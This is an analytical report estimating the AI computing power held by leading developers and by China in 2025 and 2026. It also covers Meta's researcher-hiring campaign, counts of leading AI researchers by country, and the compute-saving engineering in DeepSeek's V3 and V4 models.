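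Anthropic had published no comparable power figures, so for 2024 the researchers used reports of its cloud spending. They estimated that by the end of that year it was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent:

- $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours in a year) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Anthropic relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. A competitor's estimate is weak evidence, and it doesn't fit easily with reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's. At that ratio, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents. But a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held around 470,000, and the company rented many more elsewhere from Amazon and Google. Spending could also understate Anthropic's capacity, because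 it pays less for Amazon's and Google's own chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year. A total above 1 million H100-equivalents is more likely.

These are the estimates for the five largest American developers in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
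| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and how it divides them |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and how it divides them |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its data centres |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis that outsiders could study. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because neither parent company publishes how much computing power it gives its laboratory. OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

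The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 31 percent of all chips sold by then and 38 to 51 percent of those running, depending on how long installation took. Roughly half or more of the world's AI computing power therefore went to other uses, such as recommending videos, generating images, running open-weight models and training smaller developers' models.

### What changed in 2026

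The December 2025 table is out of date. In the spring, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centres, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of what SpaceXAI had been using. The deal shifted a large amount of computing power from one frontier developer to another without changing who owns the chips or where they are.

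Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic has probably closed much of the gap with OpenAI, though an annualized quarter is not strictly comparable with a full year's budget.

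Both companies' computing power is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI gave an example in which they start with 20 percent of the world's computing power between them and their combined share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. Long before then, they would have to outbid other users for existing capacity or wait for chip makers to expand. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production could not keep accelerating for long without unusually high economic growth to pay for it.

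### Research and serving users

Estimating how much compute a developer can devote to building better models requires knowing both its total and how much it needs for its customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training. The share for research and development was higher in 2024. Josh You's estimate of $4 billion to $5 billion for that year would be about 60 to 75 percent of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing.

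Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If they all worked on one training run at 30 percent of their peak rate for 16-bit numbers (a peak half as high as for 8-bit numbers), they would take about three weeks to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. In practice, OpenAI's chips are spread over many data centres and most of its research compute goes to experiments, but this is a rough guide to how much a leading developer can try in a year.

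Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training in 2025, so it was probably closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute. Its total was 68 percent of OpenAI's. If it used 60 percent of that for research and training, for example, it would have had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for those purposes, or 82 percent of OpenAI's amount.

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ slightly in what they cover. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and the estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips used for this. Including them could raise it by up to 25 percent. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude in a similar way, but Anthropic pays for the computing, so its estimate includes that computing, which is roughly 10 percent of the total. These chips earn money for the developer but may not be available for research, because the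 cloud company may control what runs on them.

### China: owned, located and rented

Epoch AI first estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate included chips from Huawei, which had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, measured by rated speed. It left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to the dataset at the end of April.

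Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled computing power through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as SpaceXAI was using. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding this to the legal total gives Chinese companies about 9 percent of the world's computing power (roughly 7 to 14 percent).

The researchers reached the figure in two ways. First, they listed public allegations of chips diverted to China or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The researchers reduced these amounts to allow for false allegations and for chips that never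 reached China, then scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gave about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers in China by how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

The agreement between the two results is only modest support, because both draw on some of the same cases and news reports. The detection rate is also little more than a guess, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It is much clearer that smuggling is substantial. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, also believes that public records understate it. As further evidence, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

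A count by location gives a similar share for China. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that about 10 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 500 large clusters, found 15 percent of their performance in China and about 75 percent in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because outsiders know about only some of the clusters in any country and know least about China's.

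Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allow, so counting chips by owner or location doesn't show what they can use. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. A count by location would assign those chips to Malaysia, and a count by owner would assign them to whichever company owned the servers.

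The right count depends on the question. Counting chips by location shows which government has legal authority over the data centres, and counting them by owner shows who can decide whether to renew a lease. To judge who can build or run a model, an analyst needs to know who uses the chips, but Epoch AI's estimates of use do not yet cover any Chinese developer.

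## Talent: Meta's hiring campaign and the count of leading researchers

Meta is one of the largest owners of AI chips, and billions of people use its apps. Judged by hardware and data alone, it should have been among the leading AI developers in 2025. But the Llama 4 models it released that April did poorly against rival models, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, set out to hire the people he thought Meta lacked.

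### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta came close to the frontier in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. It later advertised that Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models, had ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. However, Meta had entered an unreleased version tuned for conversation, and the version that anyone could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" its results "a little bit" by using different models for different tests.

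Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, which used 288 billion parameters for each token. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the approximate figure it gave for the Llama 4 data, the 6ND rule gives:

- 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 16 times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which came out four months earlier. Meta postponed Behemoth and then turned to a new family of models.

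SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, blamed some of Behemoth's problems on technical choices. To save computation, the engineers had split the text into blocks and let the model compare tokens only within a block, so it could not compare a token at the start of a block with the text just before it. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed this weakness before a full-sized run, and if its account is right, more chips would not have helped.

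Meta had also lost many of the people who started Llama. Business Insider found in May 2025 that only three of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper, in 2023, still worked at Meta. Some of the others had founded Mistral, a French competitor.

### The hiring campaign

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data supplier, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, the division took in FAIR, Meta's long-established research group, and the teams behind Llama and Meta's AI products.

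An internal Meta memo named 11 recruits from other companies. One was Jack Rae, who had led work on Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind. Four others, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, came from OpenAI. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) had reported their move days earlier. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of the Meta laboratory. In mid-June, before these four left, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers.

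The reported pay was very high, though much of it is hard to verify. Altman said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. For comparison, the median pay of S&P 500 chief executives was $17.1 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, denied that they had received such bonuses. Zuckerberg reportedly kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted (Lutz, 2025).

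The largest reported package was $1.5 billion over six years for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. He turned Meta down in the summer and joined in October. A Meta spokesman called the description of the offer inaccurate. The value of such packages can depend on Meta's share price and how long the employee stays.

Tulloch's package would come to $250 million a year if spread evenly. Meta spent about $72 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. An engineer who made that investment 0.35 percent more productive would have covered the cost. The offers probably grew so large because the same person is worth more to a company with more chips.

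Some of the new hires left quickly. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI within a month. It also names Avi Verma, but Meta told The Verge that Verma had never started. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its older AI groups, including FAIR. LeCun, who had worked at Meta for 12 years, left soon afterwards.

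Meta kept recruiting in 2026. By April it had hired five of Thinking Machines Lab's founding members, according to The Next Web (2026). Luke Metz, who had worked at OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, joined in August. Tulloch left in September, about eleven months into his reported six-year package. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, writes that Tulloch had waited to leave until the company launched its Muse assistant.

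### How the new models compared

The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026, ten months after the Scale AI deal. By September, Meta had released three updates. A version of the last one, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, on the Intelligence Index, a combination of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta offered that version only to selected partners at the time.

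In October Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full finished two points behind Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 on the index. In Meta's own comparison, it completed 13.1 percent of a set of legal tasks, while the closest rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 8.6 percent. Opus 5.5 scored 70.5 percent on rebuilding a whole program from scratch, and Muse Wonder Full scored 59 percent. Meta cautioned that it might not have set up its rivals' models in the best way.

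Two weeks later Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index, and Meta's position looked weaker. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5.5 first at 58. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

For the first time, most of the index came from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for. This might explain some of Meta's fall, but Artificial Analysis also changed which skills it tested. Meta was not the only developer to lose ground, since the best models' lead over the best open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12 at the same time.

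Meta was more competitive with cheap models. Its Muse Ember scored 36 in November, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and cost about a third as much per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

### Separating people from chips and management

Meta went from a failed release to models near the frontier in about 18 months. The new staff probably contributed a lot, but their effect is hard to isolate because Meta changed nearly everything else too. Riley notes that it trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a new data centre with about a gigawatt of power. Meta also gained a closer relationship with Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and replaced several separate teams with Wang's division. Over the same period, the methods available to every developer improved.

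Llama 4 is better evidence that chips and data are not enough, but Meta may have lacked good management rather than talent. It had released Llama 3 only nine months earlier, so it had at least some people who could build a strong model. A skilled group can still choose the wrong design, skip a test or split its effort among competing teams.

Epoch AI's estimates of Meta's and Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 were close enough for their ranges to overlap. Anthropic's models stayed ahead of Meta's, so a difference in chips is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Researchers hired over a summer need time to learn to work together, so one possible reason for Anthropic's lead is that it kept its teams intact. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025, before Meta's hiring campaign, that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 64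 percent of Meta's.

### What papers and code leave out

The Philadelphia Inquirer asked what these researchers know that makes them so valuable. Part of the answer is which experiments to run. Most ideas fail, so the number of useful results depends on how well people choose:

- Improvements found = experimental compute ÷ compute per trial × share of trials that succeed

Developing Olmo 3 took 6.85 million GPU-hours, enough for 685 trials of 10,000 GPU-hours each. If one in twenty of a team's ideas worked, it would have found 34 improvements. A team with better judgement, whose ideas worked one time in ten, would have found 68, about as many as the first team would have found with twice the compute. These success rates are invented, but they show why judgement becomes more valuable when each experiment takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems' "lack of taste"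 could leave human researchers as a bottleneck even when AI does much of the other work.

Large training runs also need people who can keep them going. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on up to 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, usually because of faulty hardware. The engineers still kept it training productively more than 90 percent of the time. Someone who has only worked with a few dozen chips will rarely have faced these problems.

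Much of this knowledge never reaches a published paper. Papers usually give the settings that worked, with little about how the team recognised trouble. Meta took the unusual step of publishing the engineers' logbook from the training of OPT-175B, its 2022 imitation of GPT-3. The engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. When the loss suddenly rose, they went back to an earlier copy of the model and resumed training with smaller adjustments to the parameters.

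The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics in 1974. He studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None had succeeded from written sources alone, and all the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built one. Machine learning should be easier to copy, because code is a more complete set of instructions than a description of a laser, but leading companies keep their code private.

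### What staff cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of staff costs. It covers GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and includes the cost of experiments as well as the final training run. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. When employees' equity was excluded, the staff portion fell to 19 to 33 percent.

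These models all date from 2023 or earlier. Newer figures exist for OpenAI, though they measure slightly different things. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* (2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's stock-based pay grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, which was more than its revenue. Josh You estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion to $5 billion on research and training compute that year. For 2025, The Wall Street Journal put average stock pay at about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees, or $6 billion in all. Half of OpenAI's reported cloud bill for the year, the share Epoch AI attributes to research and development, was about $8.2 billion.

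- 2024: 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 4 to 5) = 47 to 52 percent
- 2025: 6 ÷ (6 + 8.2) = 42 percent

These percentages include stock pay for salespeople and lawyers but leave out everyone's cash salaries. Stock pay is also an accounting value, not cash the company spent that year. Still, the staff share has not become trivial, even with the huge growth in chip spending.

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so its staff grew about fivefold in two years. Its computing power grew much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the number of H100-equivalents per employee rose from about 130 to more than 400. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year.

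The number of people behind a single model has grown too. GPT-3's paper had 31 authors in 2020, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000 in 2025. Companies differ in whom they list, so these counts overstate the growth in people doing the central work.

More staff do not bring proportionally more progress. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, in which L is the amount of research labour and A is the efficiency of the algorithms:

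- Rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The value of λ determines how much adding researchers helps. If it were 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate of improvement by 41 percent. If β is greater than 1, each advance makes the next one harder to find. In the model, all research labour is interchangeable, whereas Meta made its offers on the assumption that a few people were worth hundreds of times as much as an ordinary engineer.

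### Counting leading researchers by country

Governments care more about which country a researcher works in than about which company employs them. The usual source for counts by country is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, which was the research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. The tracker uses papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference that rejects about three quarters of submissions.

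According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo drew a random sample of papers and looked up every author on LinkedIn and personal websites. It recorded where each person earned a first degree, did graduate study and worked, and treated the country of the first degree as the country of origin. The sample had 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019, and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022.

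The table combines results from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
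| Working outside their country of origin | 55% | 42% |

MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so a change between the two years has to be about 10 points to stand out clearly from chance. All four changes in the table are large enough. The tracker's finding that Britain and South Korea had slightly improved their positions is much less certain.

The fall in the American share also didn't mean that fewer leading researchers worked in the United States. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, and the average paper had more authors. Scaling up the samples gives roughly 5,500 authors in the first year and 12,400 in the second, counting people again for each paper:

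- United States: 59 percent of 5,500 ≈ 3,200, then 42 percent of 12,400 ≈ 5,200
- China: 11 percent of 5,500 ≈ 600, then 28 percent of 12,400 ≈ 3,500

The American total grew by about 60 percent while China's grew almost sixfold.

The Economist traced the education of the researchers who presented papers at the 2025 conference. Half had begun their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. This is only three points above the tracker's figure for 2022, which had risen 18 points in three years. The methods differ slightly, but China's share by origin seems to have mostly stopped growing.

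The larger change since 2022 may be in where researchers work. The Economist found that in 2025, for the first time, more papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe. It also reports, in *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined.

### Who stayed in the United States

To find out whether Chinese researchers were leaving America, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample, which included 100 people who had studied in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

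With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79 and 92 percent. That range includes the historical rate for Chinese students who came for a PhD, which Sheehan and Zhuang put at about 90 percent, so there is no clear sign of an exodus, despite visa delays, criminal investigations of Chinese scientists and pandemic travel restrictions.

The result applies only to people who were already established in America in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese researchers now never come to America. The tracker's figures support this view. The share of authors who had studied in China grew by 18 percentage points by 2022, and the share working in China grew by almost as much.

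The small number of returnees also understates what China gained, because a head count gives every researcher the same weight. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Two others took senior posts at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors.

### What the count misses

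Conference papers are a poor guide to companies that keep their best work secret. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a ranking of institutions by authorship at NeurIPS in 2025. Tsinghua University came first, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. OpenAI and Anthropic, which held the top five places on the Intelligence Index the following October, were not among the top four. A researcher who moves from a university to one of these companies may stop being counted just as their work starts to affect frontier models.

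The tracker also leaves out most of the engineers who keep training runs going. MacroPolo acknowledges a debate over whether countries gain more from a large engineering workforce or a few elite researchers, but does not try to settle it. Specialists in chip design and manufacturing are missing too, because they rarely publish at NeurIPS. Taiwan would therefore rank low on this measure, even though TSMC's engineers make most of the world's AI chips.

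The results depend on how selective the count is. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 25 percent of the upper-tier work at the 2018 NeurIPS conference but only 9 percent of the work chosen for oral presentation (10 of 113 people). Broader counts generally favour China more, and The Economist's total of active researchers is broader than both of these. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, almost four times as many as in 2019, so an accepted paper now places its author in a much larger group.

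Country of first degree is also only a rough substitute for nationality. A Chinese citizen who goes to college in California counts as American, and the tracker includes Hong Kong in China. Origin also doesn't show which country benefits from someone's work. Seven of the 11 recruits in Meta's memo took their first degrees in China, including all four OpenAI researchers whose hiring Gurman and Wagner reported. According to KrASIA, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US organisations by 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. MacroPolo found that people of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent, so the Chinese-educated group was about as large as the American one.

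A count by employer avoids this problem but quickly goes out of date. Metz rejoined OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab early in 2026 and had moved to Meta by late August. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes him as the latest of several leading researchers to move between rival laboratories.

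## DeepSeek: strong models with limited chips

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, publishes more about how it builds its models than its leading American rivals do. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which already owned thousands of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies own only about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power, and US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of the country. DeepSeek is therefore a good test of how far data, software and talent can make up for a shortage of hardware.

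### What V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's report on V3, the model it released in December 2024, gives the chip hours for the final training run. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

- Pretraining: 2,664,000 GPU-hours
- Training on longer texts: 119,000 GPU-hours
- Post-training: 5,000 GPU-hours
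- Cost: 2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The reported chip hours are believable. By the 6ND rule, V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that in the reported hours means the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak rate for 16-bit numbers. The Olmo 3 team reached about 30 percent.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the report says the total excludes earlier research and experiments. Many people missed this in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put the true computing cost at closer to half a billion dollars. But that is about what the research firm SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had spent on chips over its whole history, and those chips also trained other models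 and served users.

The share of computing that other developers used for final training runs gives a better guess at V3's full computing cost. If final runs took 18 percent, as they did for Olmo 3, the total was about $31 million. If they took 10 percent, as estimated for OpenAI in 2024, it was $56 million. Neither figure includes salaries. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training for R1 at $294,000.

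### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a small one called Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, gives the parameters and tokens needed for the 6ND rule. For V4-Pro:

- 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4.1-Flash, which also reads images, followed in September. It uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The table uses the higher number because the model predicts every token during training.

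| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

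V4-Pro's pretraining took three times as much compute as V3's, but about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The V4 report's published chapters on training do not give chip hours. At V3's efficiency, V4-Pro would have needed 7.9 million H800 hours, which would cost about $16 million at $2 an hour. That would have taken 160 days on V3's cluster, so DeepSeek probably had more or faster chips by then.

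The smaller models suggest that methods and data improved quickly. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests, though its pretraining took less compute than V3's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash was on par with V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding before post-training, with less than half the compute by the 6ND rule. DeepSeek made these comparisons itself, but it tested its models in the same way and had little reason to make its older ones look bad.

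DeepSeek does not seem short of text either. It trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, including images, more than the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. The team threw out machine translations and text written by weaker models because it judged that such text mostly repeats existing information. It also hired more subject experts to help define what good data looks like. According to the report, the team made substantive changes only to the data in post-training, not to the training methods. It built automated systems to generate tasks and simulated workplaces, then had the model practise on more of them.

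This practice needs hardware that a count of AI chips leaves out. The V4 report describes a cluster that runs hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once, so that models can write code, run it and get the results.

### How the engineering saves computation

The largest saving in compute comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of V4-Pro contains 384 small networks, or experts, and a router that picks six of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 3 percent of the model's parameters. If every token used all 1.6 trillion, pretraining on the same text would take 33 times as much compute.

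The design saves arithmetic but not memory, since the chips still have to hold every expert. They also have to send each token's data to whichever chips hold its experts and collect the results. DeepSeek's engineers split this work into waves, so that a chip calculates for one group of experts while the links carry data for the next. If h is the width of the network and d the width of an expert, each visit to an expert takes 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes:

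- Operations per byte = 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 2 × 3,072 = 6,144

As long as a chip does no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links carry one byte, communication adds no delay, so faster links would not help. The method ran inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong code without it, and it reduces the disadvantage of chips with slow links, such as the H800.

Long texts pose another problem. To avoid recalculating everything for each new token, a model stores some numbers about every token it has already processed. Engineers call this store the KV cache. In ordinary attention, the model consults the entry for every earlier token, so a text of a million tokens requires a million comparisons in each layer. V4-Pro uses two cheaper kinds of attention, which alternate through most of the network:

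- Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000. A quick, low-precision search then picks the 1,024 most relevant.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800, and consults them all.

Both kinds also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much compute per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache.

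V4.1-Flash goes further by having several layers share the same entries, which take up 890 bytes per token in total, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first language model needed 437 times as much, so a million tokens would have filled the memory of five H100s. This saving matters a great deal for agents, which may go back to the same instructions and files hundreds of times during a task.

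The third saving is low-precision arithmetic. Shorter numbers are usually faster to process and take up less memory, but they introduce rounding errors. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. For V4, it stored the experts' parameters in 4 bits and simulated the rounding during post-training so the model could adapt to it. Current chips do not calculate faster with this mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so for now the gain is in memory.

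These methods are difficult to get right. V4's loss repeatedly jumped during training, and returning to an earlier copy of the model did not prevent further jumps. The team traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It capped those values and, whenever a jump occurred, temporarily used an older copy of the parameters to choose the experts. According to the report, nobody fully understands why this works. Other companies can now copy both fixes, but DeepSeek had to find them during an expensive run.

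All this is further reason to doubt the low efficiency factor of 2.3 that the study of 809 models gave DeepSeek.

### CUDA, CANN and the chips used for training

A researcher who wants to multiply two tables of numbers usually writes one line of code in a general framework such as PyTorch. On Nvidia's chips, CUDA turns that line into instructions the chip can run. It includes a programming language, a compiler and libraries of kernels (small programs that engineers have tuned for each generation of chip). CANN does the same job for Huawei's Ascend chips.

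Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips arrange their memory and arithmetic units differently, so a kernel written for CUDA won't run on an Ascend. Engineers have to rewrite and retune it. CUDA dates from 2007 and has far more users than Huawei's software, so more of its bugs have been found and fixed. The standard libraries on either platform are often not enough for a company with unusual designs like DeepSeek's.

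DeepSeek wrote many of V4's kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language whose compiler can produce code for different chips. It also tested its method for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The version it released runs on Nvidia's CUDA, however, so a blogger quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* goes too far in concluding that V4 is "from top to bottom, a model designed for domestic chips".

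DeepSeek has not said which chips it used to train V4. ChinaTalk's writers believe it used Nvidia chips, though in one place they say "probably". They also translate a report in which 36Kr, a Chinese news outlet, attributed V4's delay partly to an attempt to move training to Ascend chips and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. The Financial Times had reported something similar in August 2025.

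It is less clear which Nvidia chips DeepSeek had. ChinaTalk describes the company as stuck with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, but The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the secret data centres this would involve. If The Information is right, V4 is weaker evidence of what a developer can do without the best chips, although its compute was still small by American standards.

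### Where the shortage showed

DeepSeek's own figures make it possible to estimate roughly how many tokens V4-Pro can write on one chip. In early 2025 the company disclosed that a server with eight H800s, running V3 and R1, wrote an average of 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip. Writing a token takes about 2N FLOP, and an H800 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

- V3's theoretical limit: 1,979 trillion ÷ (2 × 37 billion) = 26,700 tokens per second
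- Share achieved: 1,850 ÷ 26,700 = 7 percent
- V4-Pro at the same share: 1,979 trillion ÷ (2 × 49 billion) × 0.07 ≈ 1,400 tokens per second

That is about 120 million tokens a day. The real rate could be higher, because V4's smaller cache lets a chip serve more users at once, or lower, because its experts take up more memory. On the day DeepSeek described, its service generated 168 billion tokens. V4-Pro would need about 1,400 H800s running constantly to generate that many, and more chips to process the users' requests.

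DeepSeek evidently did not have enough chips. In a footnote to its V4 announcement, translated by ChinaTalk, it warned that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. It expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. The launch price was $3.48 per million output tokens. At 1,400 tokens per second, a busy chip would earn more than $17 an hour, while renting one cost around $2. Some of the difference pays for idle hours, research and the chips that process incoming requests, but the high price also helps to ration a scarce service.

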